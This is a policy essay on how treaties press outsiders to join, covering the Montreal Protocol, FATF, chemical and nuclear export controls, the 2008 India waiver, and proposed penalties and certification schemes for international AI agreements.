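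The penalty had two limits. Members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but gave up the idea as impractical. A non-member could also escape the restrictions by supplying data to show that it already obeyed the treaty's controls. Members were therefore penalising states for failing to follow the controls, and signing the treaty was only the easiest way for a state to prove that it followed them.

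Developing countries that joined could delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year. China and India still refused to join. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four, and demand was rising fast in both. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) reports that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled the world's 1986 output of CFCs even if all four had kept to the lenient timetable.

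Both governments argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to stop it. India also worried that its companies could not make the substitute chemicals and would have to buy them from Western manufacturers. Some Indian critics called this green imperialism.

Members met in London in June 1990 to revise the treaty. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* lists 42 non-member states that also attended, including China and India, which had spent the previous year lobbying for an international fund. The members agreed to create one that would pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, and they agreed to help those countries get the technology. The fund started with $160 million for three years and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. China ratified in June 1991 and India a year later. Every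 member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty.

### Whether the penalty or the payment brought them in

The treaty included trade limits from 1987, but for three years they did not persuade China or India to join. Both joined soon after members offered money. This timing suggests that the money mattered more than the trade limits, and the two studies that look most closely at the decisions support that view. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, call the fund the dominant incentive for China. Pfluger reaches the same conclusion for both countries, but gives the wish to avoid sanctions more weight in India's case.

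But Zhao and Ortolano's interviews with Chinese officials show how much the penalty mattered. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator factories, wanted China to join because members would otherwise stop buying Chinese refrigerators. The Ministry of Chemical Industry and the State Planning Commission were opposed because they feared factory closures and slower growth. When the government asked its ministries to weigh the costs and benefits, they focused mainly on trade and agreed that China should hold out for aid. China also imported 40% of the CFCs it used in 1991, and would have lost much of that supply in 1993 if it had stayed out.

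The trade threat seems to have made China want a deal, and the bargaining was then about the price. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 10, that the fund pays 9, and that losing trade with members costs 2. With only the penalty, the country refuses, because it loses 10 by joining and 2 by refusing. With only the payment, it still refuses, because it loses 1 by joining and nothing by refusing. With both, it loses 1 by joining and 2 by refusing, so it joins. The penalty also lets the donors pay just over 8 instead of just over 10.

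South Korea is better evidence that the penalty can work by itself. It exported large numbers of refrigerators and other appliances, and it joined in 1992 without asking the fund to pay for its conversion.

Financial aid alone was less effective for methyl bromide, a pesticide that members added to the treaty in a 1992 amendment. China had still not ratified that amendment when Zhao and Ortolano wrote in 2003, although it could not get most of the related aid without ratifying it. Chinese farmers relied on the pesticide, and the agriculture ministry doubted that the alternatives would work in Chinese soil.

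Donors were also slower to pay once the developing countries had joined. The fund was nearly $10 million short for approved types of project in December 1994, and some experts told Zhao and Ortolano that rich countries had lost interest after getting the ratifications they wanted. Down To Earth's *The phase continues* (1995) reported that India had received just over $10 million of an expected $2 billion. A government offered similar funding to join an AI agreement would be wise to ask for some of the money before it joins.

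### Tariffs for countries outside a climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus calculated how large a penalty a climate agreement would need. He imagined a group of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price at home and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on the goods' carbon content, because duties that do are complicated and put too little pressure on outsiders.

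Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club survived. With a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. A price of $50 required a higher tariff. At $100, even a 10% tariff could not hold a large club together, because many regions preferred to pay the tariff.

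This club avoids a problem in Barrett's models, where members who punish a country for leaving also hurt themselves. A large importer can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep its customers, so members would have little reason to drop the tariff.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation against them. But if the United States were outside, it would probably respond with its own tariffs, which could turn a small gain for the members into a loss within weeks.

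Trade law is an obstacle even without retaliation. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to treat the same product differently depending on where it comes from. They allow exceptions, for instance to protect health or conserve natural resources. A trade lawyer who advised the ozone negotiators thought those exceptions would cover their trade limits, and no government ever challenged the limits. A tariff on every product from a country with the wrong climate policy would be much harder to defend, because most of the products have little to do with the harm.

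The European Union has chosen the narrower method that Nordhaus thought weak. Since January 2026 it has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making goods like steel and cement. India calls the charge discriminatory. Turkey, which sells a lot to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to create its own carbon market, partly so that its exporters would pay at home instead of at the EU's border.

### Controls on chemicals and on money

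Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also restrict trade with non-members. They may send the most dangerous chemicals only to one another. In 2000 they ended all trade with non-members in a second group of chemicals, including thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Non-members can still buy more common chemicals from members if the buyer's government certifies that the use is peaceful.

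The threat of exclusion probably had its greatest effect in the United States. Several senators opposed the convention, but its trade rules led the American chemical industry to lobby for it. The industry warned that companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out, though it may have exaggerated. President Clinton and many military leaders also supported the convention. The Senate gave its consent in April 1997, five days before the convention took effect.

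Only four states remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's nuclear programme, which matters far more to it than losing trade in a few chemicals. Syria also stayed outside until 2013, when it joined under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) penalises outsiders, though it is not based on a treaty. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has about 40 members. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative. None of them was a member or had a vote on its standards. By October 2006 they had all done enough to get off the list. Israel passed its first money-laundering law within weeks of its listing in June 2000, came off in 2002, and became a member in 2018.

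FATF cannot fine countries, but its lists work because banks question or refuse money from the countries on them. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that being on the milder "grey list" reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The United Arab Emirates, which is represented in FATF only through a regional body, spent two years on that list before tightening its controls enough to be removed in February 2024. The blacklist has done much less to change North Korea, which had little foreign banking to lose.

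In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former chair of FATF's Risk Group, proposes an AI pact that also does without trust. The two countries would agree on early warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves, and both would slow specified work when a sign appeared. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each country is better off complying. It is hard to see who could impose those consequences, since banks can drop customers from a small country but not from the United States or China.

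### Certifying countries and withholding chips

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues applied the FATF idea to AI. A new international organisation would certify governments that supervise AI companies to an agreed standard. Members would ban imports from uncertified countries if AI was part of the supply chain, and could stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to them. To be certified, a country might have to impose both bans itself, so each new member would add to the pressure on countries still outside.

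The import ban would be hard to enforce for the same reason as a ban on circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. A customs officer cannot tell whether the engineers who designed a car used AI, and so many companies now use it that a strict rule would cover most of world trade. A ban on AI services from uncertified countries would be easier to enforce, but it would put less pressure on governments whose companies sell none.

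The organisation would also need an agreed standard, and governments' rules do not yet provide one. Schwab and colleagues found that their twenty middle-power jurisdictions regulate similar subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose models their rules cover, only the European Union and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. FATF had already worked on its recommendations for ten years when it first listed outsiders.

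Chips are easier to count than AI-assisted products. In 2024 the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe proposed Chips for Peace, an arrangement whose members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and keep chips from countries that accepted neither duty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes chip controls, visa bans and other sanctions.

Refusing to sell chips costs the seller money, so it is a less believable threat than a tariff. When the United States restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. The losses from a chip embargo would also fall on a few countries, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which would give up sales, while Norway could support it at almost no cost.

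### A middle-power agreement against superintelligence

The most ambitious plan of this kind starts without either superpower. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence, and that their default course is to ally with a superpower and hope it respects their independence afterwards, which it calls the "Vassal's Wager". It proposes that they instead sign a binding treaty to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

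Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would jointly impose penalties fixed in advance, escalating from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

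None of this would begin until the signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people. This minimum participation clause protects the first signatories from having to confront a superpower alone. The threshold would be very hard to meet without India, which has joined none of the four AI texts compared earlier. The European Union has roughly 18% of world output but less than 6% of the population. Adding India raises these shares to about 21% and 23%. If Japan, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Mexico joined the European Union instead, the group would still have too few people.

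More seriously, the coalition might not survive pressure from the United States on the members that depend on it most. All members would promise to share the losses from retaliation, but they could not replace the American military protection South Korea relies on or the American chips the United Arab Emirates uses. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the group together, but they would also deter the hedging states that an easy exit was meant to attract.

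The plan works best early. The paper accepts that a superpower that believes superintelligence is close may put up with total economic isolation for a while in the hope of winning everything. Force against nuclear-armed countries would then be the only option left.

Forethought, a research organisation, recommends nearly the opposite. It thinks American companies are the most likely to build superintelligence, but is unsure whether the United States or China will build it first. Under its plan, allied middle powers would help the United States and use its need for them against China as leverage. They would give up most of their chance of stopping development, and might get some say in what happens next. The plan also depends on the United States keeping its side of the bargain once it has what it needs.

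### Market access under the EU AI Act

The European Union already makes foreign companies follow its AI rules, whatever their home states have signed. The AI Act of 2024 covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, so the company must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

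Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine such companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to order them to withdraw a model. A company cannot avoid this by refusing to sign the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the act still binds the company.

The EU's AI Act gives a government almost no reason to join an agreement. An American company faces the same duties as a Canadian one, although Canada signed the Call for Control and the United States did not. The one small exception is that if a country makes an agreement with the EU, its testing bodies may be allowed to approve some high-risk AI products for sale in the EU. The EU could try something similar for frontier models by accepting tests from the national institutes of countries that joined a safety agreement.

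Equal treatment makes the act easier to defend under trade law than a ban based on where a product comes from, but it has not prevented threats of retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. Companies can also withhold products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new model that handled images out of the EU and blamed unclear regulation.

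The EU can take that risk because it has about 450 million fairly rich consumers. Barbados has only about 280,000 people, so if its prime minister made a "kill switch" a condition of sale, as she has suggested, most AI companies could leave and lose little revenue. Small countries would have to set such conditions together.

### Threats that work before anyone carries them out

The best evidence on penalties for dangerous technology comes from nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s the US Congress began passing laws that cut off aid to countries that took certain steps towards a bomb. The policy looks like a failure if judged by the sanctions the United States then imposed. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses a count by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who found that sanctions stopped a weapons programme already under way in only three of 22 cases.

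Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this figure misses most of the effect of sanctions because of a *selection effect*. A government that depends on American trade, aid or protection expects to be penalised and never starts a programme, so it doesn't appear among the 22 cases. The governments that do start one mostly have little to lose, and sanctions rarely persuade them to stop.

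The record of imposed sanctions can understate how well the threat of sanctions works. In a simple example, ten countries each value a bomb at 10, and sanctions would do harm of 15 to eight of them but only 3 to the other two. The eight never start a programme, while the two start, are sanctioned and carry on. An observer who looks only at imposed sanctions finds that they failed both times, even though the threat stopped eight programmes out of ten.

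Miller tested the idea with worldwide data from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that dependence on the United States began to discourage weapons programmes once the threat became believable in the late 1970s, as the argument predicts. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, a profile of the researcher, reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. Those two, Iran and Iraq, depended very little on the United States.

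South Korea and Taiwan had started before the threat was clear, which is why sanctions could still surprise them into stopping.

In the same decade, the NPT took effect, in 1970, and the main suppliers began to coordinate their export controls after India's 1974 test. Miller's statistics account for whether each country had ratified the NPT. But Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in the roundtable, points out that the treaty may have changed expectations even among countries that had not joined, and that a comparison of the years before and after 1976 cannot easily separate this from the effect of American law. Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, thinks the Soviet Union deserves more of the credit, because the superpowers were working together to stop the spread of the bomb.

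Coe also doubts Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. France and Pakistan turned down American inducements, but Coe thinks they expected to receive the benefits whether or not they gave up their programmes. The ozone fund avoided this problem because only members could draw on it.

A threat of penalties also fails if complying does not prevent them. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller lists governments that Washington punished after they had limited their weapons programmes. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow Libya's leader. Iran was keeping to its 2015 nuclear deal when the Trump administration left it and brought back sanctions. A state that joined an AI agreement to secure its chip supply would want assurance that the next US president could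 not stop the shipments anyway.

Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested them in 1998. This may mean that the threat of sanctions still works, or that no partner has recently tried hard enough to test it.

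Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, is less pessimistic about the overall risk but agrees that sanctions are losing force. Countries are learning to do without the dollar. Russia now dominates the market for civilian reactors, China's share is growing, and neither country requires the safeguards that the United States usually demands from buyers. Miller expects the United States to keep its influence over allies like Japan and South Korea, which need its protection, but to have much less over Iran.

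### Which penalties could work for AI

A penalty works when members control something that outsiders need and cannot soon replace. CFC makers needed export markets, and banks in a listed country need to deal with banks in New York and London. For AI, members could withhold four obvious things.

| What members could withhold | Who would feel it most | How soon outsiders could replace it | Main cost to members |
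|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | States planning large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates | Partly now, with Chinese chips that are slower and scarcer | Lost sales |
| Chip-making machines | China | Many years for the most advanced | About a third of ASML's machine sales |
| Access to frontier models | Companies that need the newest abilities | About three months, by downloading a rival | Lost customers |
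| The EU market | Frontier companies | Hard to replace, since few markets are as rich | American retaliation and late access to new models |

Model access is the weakest of the four, because so many good models are free to download. Chips are stronger for now, but a penalty based on them speeds up the search for substitutes. After the United States tightened its export controls in 2022, China put more money and political effort into its own chip industry, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed. Training is also getting cheaper, and Persuasion magazine published a warning that hardware could become impossible to monitor within a few years.

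China could also supply chips to countries that a Western club excluded. It does not yet make enough advanced chips for its own companies, so it could not replace Nvidia everywhere, but it might spare some for a Gulf state or a large African country with which it wanted closer ties. Each sale would weaken the penalty for everyone else. If China were in the club, a small or medium-sized country would have almost no other supplier, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want both superpowers as founders.

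The United Arab Emirates is probably the easiest middle power to influence this way. It needs foreign chips, has no quick substitute, and has changed its laws before to get off a list. India would be harder because it has a large market and a long record of refusing terms it considers unequal, although it did join the ozone treaty when the threat of trade restrictions came with funding. The United States controls much of the chip supply itself, so a club without it could do little to penalise it beyond closing markets.

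## The case for special arrangements with outsiders: India, Israel and Pakistan after the NPT

A penalty does little good once a state has lived with it for decades and plainly will not join. India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed outside the NPT since 1968, and all three have nuclear weapons. Supporters of special arrangements think members should stop demanding full membership from such states and accept partial commitments, such as inspections at some reactors or a promise not to export dangerous equipment. Critics answer that members have to give the outsider benefits in return, and that other states will then see they can gain by refusing to join.

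The NPT leaves little room for compromise. Because of the 1967 cut-off, India could join only by giving up its weapons, and changing the cut-off would need the consent of most members, including all five recognised nuclear powers. Governments that want binding commitments from India therefore have to negotiate them outside the treaty.

### Inspecting a plant and inspecting a country

NPT members without nuclear weapons accept *full-scope safeguards*, which cover all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Inspectors can therefore check a country's nuclear accounts as a whole. If a fuel factory reports sending out 100 tonnes of uranium and the country's reactor operators report receiving 98, the country has to explain the difference.

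*Facility-specific safeguards* are older and narrower. As the IAEA describes them, a state accepts inspections of specified plants or materials, and inspectors also track the plutonium or enriched uranium those plants produce. They have no right to visit other plants, so they can be certain that nothing is missing from a specified reactor and still know nothing about another one nearby.

India, Israel and Pakistan have each put some civilian plants under agreements of this kind, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, notes that inspectors in all three countries see only what the government has declared.

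Full-scope safeguards can fail too. Iraq was an NPT member when it began a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. The programme employed seven thousand people, and inspectors missed it for nearly a decade, according to *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008). The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

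### From the 1974 test to the 2005 agreement

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both peacefully, and said it had kept the promise because the explosion was peaceful. The test prompted seven countries, including the Soviet Union, to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. They drew up the Trigger List of materials and equipment whose export they would control.

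At first, a state outside the NPT could buy a reactor if it accepted inspections at that plant alone. Verdier calls this a loophole, and writes that the United States and the Soviet Union closed it by demanding full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear facilities, from their own customers. But other suppliers wanted the business, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for thirteen years. In 1992, after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's programme, its members made full-scope safeguards a condition of nearly all new sales. India could then buy very little, though Russia went ahead with the sale of two reactors under an earlier contract.

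India's nuclear tests in May 1998 brought more penalties. The United States cut off most aid and arms sales, opposed World Bank loans and restricted exports to many Indian companies and laboratories. Pakistan tested its own weapons two weeks after India, and the UN Security Council called on both countries to join the NPT, but neither did. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on both in September 2001, when it wanted their help after the September 11 attacks.

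By 2005 the American government saw India as a useful counterweight to China. On 18 July President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced an exchange of commitments. Bush would ask Congress and the other suppliers to allow nuclear trade with India. Singh would separate India's civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and accept an Additional Protocol for them. India would also continue its halt on nuclear tests and not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology, the two ways to make bomb material, to countries that lacked it.

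Neither India nor the United States meant their nuclear deal to limit India's weapons. *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, records their agreement that its purpose was "not to constrain India's strategic programme".

### Which reactors India opened

The ministry's document sets out how India would divide its nuclear industry.

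| Part of the programme | What India offered | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal power reactors | Inspections at 14 of 22 by 2014 | The other eight |
| Fast breeder reactors | Nothing | Both reactors at Kalpakkam |
| Research reactors | To close CIRUS in 2010 | Dhruva, which makes plutonium for weapons |
| Reprocessing | Inspections at one Tarapur plant, some of the time | Other plants |
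| Future reactors | Inspections at those India calls civilian | The rest |

The plan would raise the inspected share of India's thermal power capacity from 19% to 65%. That overstates the gain, because inspectors already visited four of the 14 reactors, and two more, the Russian units, would have been inspected anyway under the terms of their sale. The plan would add inspections only at the other eight, which are Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each, about a fifth of the size of a typical American one.

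India alone decided what counted as civilian. It could leave out a plant if inspections might harm national security, or because the plant stood inside a larger military site. Its most important omission was the breeder programme, because a breeder reactor can make more plutonium than it uses, and some of that plutonium is very well suited to weapons. India said the technology was still experimental.

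The Congressional Research Service (2006), which advises the US Congress, wrote that the administration seemed to be asking for a "lower level of assurance" than full-scope safeguards provide. It added that some American experts thought the plan's credibility depended on which types of plant India opened to inspection, as well as how many.

The plan left India with three groups of nuclear plants instead of two, according to the Belfer Center's *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*: inspected civilian plants, uninspected civilian plants and military plants. Outsiders cannot see how the uninspected civilian plants overlap with the other two groups. An overlap can arise at Tarapur, for example, because India agreed to inspections of the reprocessing plant there only in "campaigns", so the plant can be under safeguards one month and outside them the next.

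### The 2008 waiver

India first needed a safeguards agreement. The IAEA's draft (2008) was an "umbrella agreement", which India had requested so that it could add plants later by notifying the agency. The agency's board approved it on 1 August 2008, and it took effect in May 2009, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009). India had promised to keep its civilian plants under inspection permanently, but it also reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stopped.

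The suppliers were harder to persuade because they decide by consensus. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland held out for stricter conditions. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had opposed the deal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that all 45 members adopted an American proposal on 6 September, after a three-day meeting in Vienna.

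*Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lets members sell nuclear goods to India for inspected civilian plants, although India does not open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. Members kept their existing restraints on sensitive exports and agreed to tell one another about approved sales. They based the decision on steps that India had "voluntarily taken", including its export controls and its halt on nuclear tests.

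The waiver does not specify what would happen if India tested again, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) noted the next day. Any supplier can call a meeting if it thinks circumstances require one, but a test would not automatically stop trade. American law is stricter, because Congress had provided that its own exemption for India would end after a test.

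*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008) welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the Group's decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions".

### Three groups admitted India and one did not

India next tried to join the groups whose export rules it was following. It entered the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and related technology in December 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in January 2018. It applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016 but is still not a member.

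All four groups decide by consensus, and China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which probably explains most of the difference. China has argued that members should belong to the NPT, or at least that the group should agree on rules for all outsiders before admitting any. Pakistan applied in the same month as India, so such rules would have to cover both.

Several other governments also wanted general criteria. Every new member gets a veto, so if India entered first, it could keep Pakistan out permanently. In late 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had just chaired the group, circulated a draft under which an applicant would promise not to block other applicants in its position. The group did not adopt it.

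India therefore follows the suppliers' rules without a vote on them. But the waiver calls for the group's chair to consult India about changes, which gives India more influence than other outsiders have.

### Israel's unwritten arrangement

Israel has no public deal of this kind. It joined the IAEA in 1957 and lets inspectors into a small American-supplied research reactor at Soreq, but not into the one at Dimona. In 1969 President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir apparently reached a private understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel to sign the NPT, and Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one. Verdier notes that American diplomats also used Israel's assurance that it "will not introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East to help persuade Egypt not to build its own.

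Israel has accepted more rules on exports. In 1991, facing American sanctions over its missile cooperation with South Africa, it agreed to follow the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, though it has never joined. In 2007 it suggested general criteria for allowing the nuclear suppliers to trade with states outside the NPT, and it expected to meet them. The suppliers instead made an exception for India alone.

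Silence has suited both Israel and the United States, because it lets Israel avoid inspections at Dimona and spares the United States from defending an exemption in public. But other countries have no written terms to check and no say in the arrangement.

### Pakistan's reactors from China

Pakistan asked for the same deal as India. Bush refused during a visit to Islamabad in March 2006, saying the two countries had different needs and histories. Two years earlier, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadir Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so few governments would have trusted a Pakistani promise on exports.

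China supplied Pakistan instead. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it said its existing agreements with Pakistan could continue. It later gave the same justification for supplying new reactors, despite American objections. China has built six power reactors in Pakistan, and the IAEA inspects all of them.

As a result, inspectors can enter every power reactor in Pakistan, which they cannot do in India. This access hardly limits Pakistan's weapons, because the plutonium for them comes from separate reactors at Khushab that inspectors do not visit. The share of power reactors under safeguards is therefore a poor measure of what an arrangement has achieved in either country.

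Pakistan still objects to the different treatment. In *Eroding Multilateral Architecture and Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime*, Pakistani diplomats Ahmed and Khan call for non-discriminatory criteria for joining the export-control groups.

### What members got for the deal with India

Defenders of the deal can point to real gains. Inspectors now visit eight Indian-built reactors that were closed to them before, along with any plant that uses imported fuel. India has since opened more plants to inspection, and the IAEA regularly publishes an updated list, according to BIS, the American export-control agency. India's export laws match the suppliers' lists, and the country has not tested a weapon since 1998.

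India would probably have done some of this anyway. It passed a new export law in May 2005, two months before the joint statement, and it had never run anything like Khan's network. It had also already halted nuclear tests for seven years.

The critics' most concrete complaint is that importing uranium could free India's own supply for weapons. India mines little uranium, and in 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity for lack of fuel. Suppose a country mines 300 tonnes a year, uses 40 for weapons, and has power reactors that need 450. The reactors get 260 tonnes and run at 58% of capacity. If the country can now import 250 tonnes for its inspected reactors, its other reactors need only 200 tonnes of domestic uranium. That leaves 100 tonnes for weapons, with every reactor running at full capacity. Inspectors would find no misuse of the imported uranium, because all of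 it would have gone to the inspected reactors.

This argument is sound, but it may not matter much in India's case. A warhead needs about five kilograms of plutonium, and making that much takes roughly six tonnes of natural uranium. India seems to have added about seven warheads a year since 2008, which would have taken around 40 tonnes of uranium a year. It could have supplied that much without imports by generating less electricity. The number of reactors making weapons plutonium is more likely to have limited its arsenal.

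| State | Warheads, January 2008 | Warheads, January 2026 | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 60–70 | About 190 | Public waiver |
| Pakistan | About 60 | About 170 | No waiver, reactors from China |
| Israel | About 80 | About 90 | Unwritten understanding |

The recent figures are estimates from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The older figures come from SIPRI's 2008 yearbook.

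India's and Pakistan's arsenals both nearly tripled, although Pakistan got no waiver. This suggests that imported uranium didn't drive India's growth, but the deal could still have sped up both programmes, because Pakistan builds weapons partly in response to India. The Belfer Center points out that a state's nuclear build-up inevitably affects how its rivals see the threat.

Pakistan's diplomacy is clearer evidence that the waiver did harm. Since 2009 Pakistan has blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. One reason it gives is that the waiver lets India build a larger stockpile. The suppliers had granted India the waiver partly because it supported the treaty.

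### Whether members lost faith in the NPT

No member has left the NPT because of the India deal. Only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal, and it did so two years before Bush and Singh's joint statement. WILPF counted 189 ratifications in 2008, and the United Nations (2026) counts 191 parties.

Iran could be the next state to leave the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on 13 November that members of parliament were discussing withdrawal. Ten days later, Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026) reported that Ebrahim Azizi, the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided. The debate follows this year's American and Israeli attack on Iran and has little to do with India. Still, Iranian politicians can point out that Israel, a nuclear-armed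 state outside the treaty, took part in attacking a member.

Members that feel cheated can refuse to do more without taking the extreme step of withdrawing. Egypt will not accept the Additional Protocol while Israel remains outside the treaty. In 2015 the members' five-yearly review conference failed over plans for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which were aimed largely at Israel. The 2026 conference failed too, although *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes this to disputes among a few states, including Iran and the United States. The quiet tolerance of Israel has probably damaged members' trust more than the public deal with India.

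### Why one treaty comes with so many private deals

Verdier offers a reason for founders to combine a universal treaty with private deals. A treaty gives every member the same terms, so founders must offer enough to satisfy the most reluctant member, which gives the others more than they need to join. Private deals avoid this excess, but each takes effort to negotiate. The founders therefore do best with a treaty for states that give up little by joining and private deals for those that give up more. They exclude and penalise any state that would need too much in return for joining.

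On this account, Mexico and Senegal joined on the treaty's terms alone, while South Korea and Taiwan also needed American protection and some threats. Getting India, Israel and Pakistan to join would have taken more than other states were willing to do.

Suppose ten states would need payments of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 to give up nuclear weapons. The founders gain 10 from each state that agrees, and every treaty or private deal costs them 2.5 to negotiate.

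| Founders' plan | States that join | Total cost | Founders' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty that pays everyone 5 | 5 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Private deals only | 7 | 45.5 | 24.5 |
| A treaty that pays 3, plus four private deals | 7 | 43.5 | 26.5 |

The combination is best. The eighth state stays out because it would cost 8 plus 2.5, which is more than it is worth.

Verdier tested the theory on the dates when up to 157 countries ratified the NPT. In any given year, a country with a long-standing rival was 41% less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A defence guarantee from a superpower made ratification 71% more likely, except among members of the Rio Pact, an alliance of the United States and Latin American countries. Both results fit the idea that countries with dangerous neighbours need more in return for joining, and that a powerful ally can provide some of it.

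The paper came out in the summer of 2008, just before the waiver. Its model does not allow for a state that is partly bound, but the example can be extended to include one. Suppose the eighth state would open some of its plants for a payment of 1, and the founders value this at 5. After the payment and 2.5 in negotiating costs, the founders gain 1.5, so they should make the deal.

The deal could still cause an overall loss if it changes what the members expect. In Verdier's model, when the penalty for staying out falls by 1, the payment needed to bring in each member rises by 1. If all seven members come to expect outsiders to do better by 1, keeping them in requires another 7 in payments. The deal is worthwhile only if each member's expectation changes by less than about 0.2.

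Special arrangements with outsiders do less harm once most countries have joined. From 1977 to 1991, when nuclear suppliers were competing for customers and outsiders could choose among them, countries ratified the NPT at about half the rate of the years before and after, by Verdier's estimate. Other things changed in those years too, but weak penalties for staying out may well have kept some countries from joining. By 2008, when India received its waiver, almost every country had joined and few wanted a bomb, so the waiver could discourage very few countries from joining.

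### Associate status in an AI agreement

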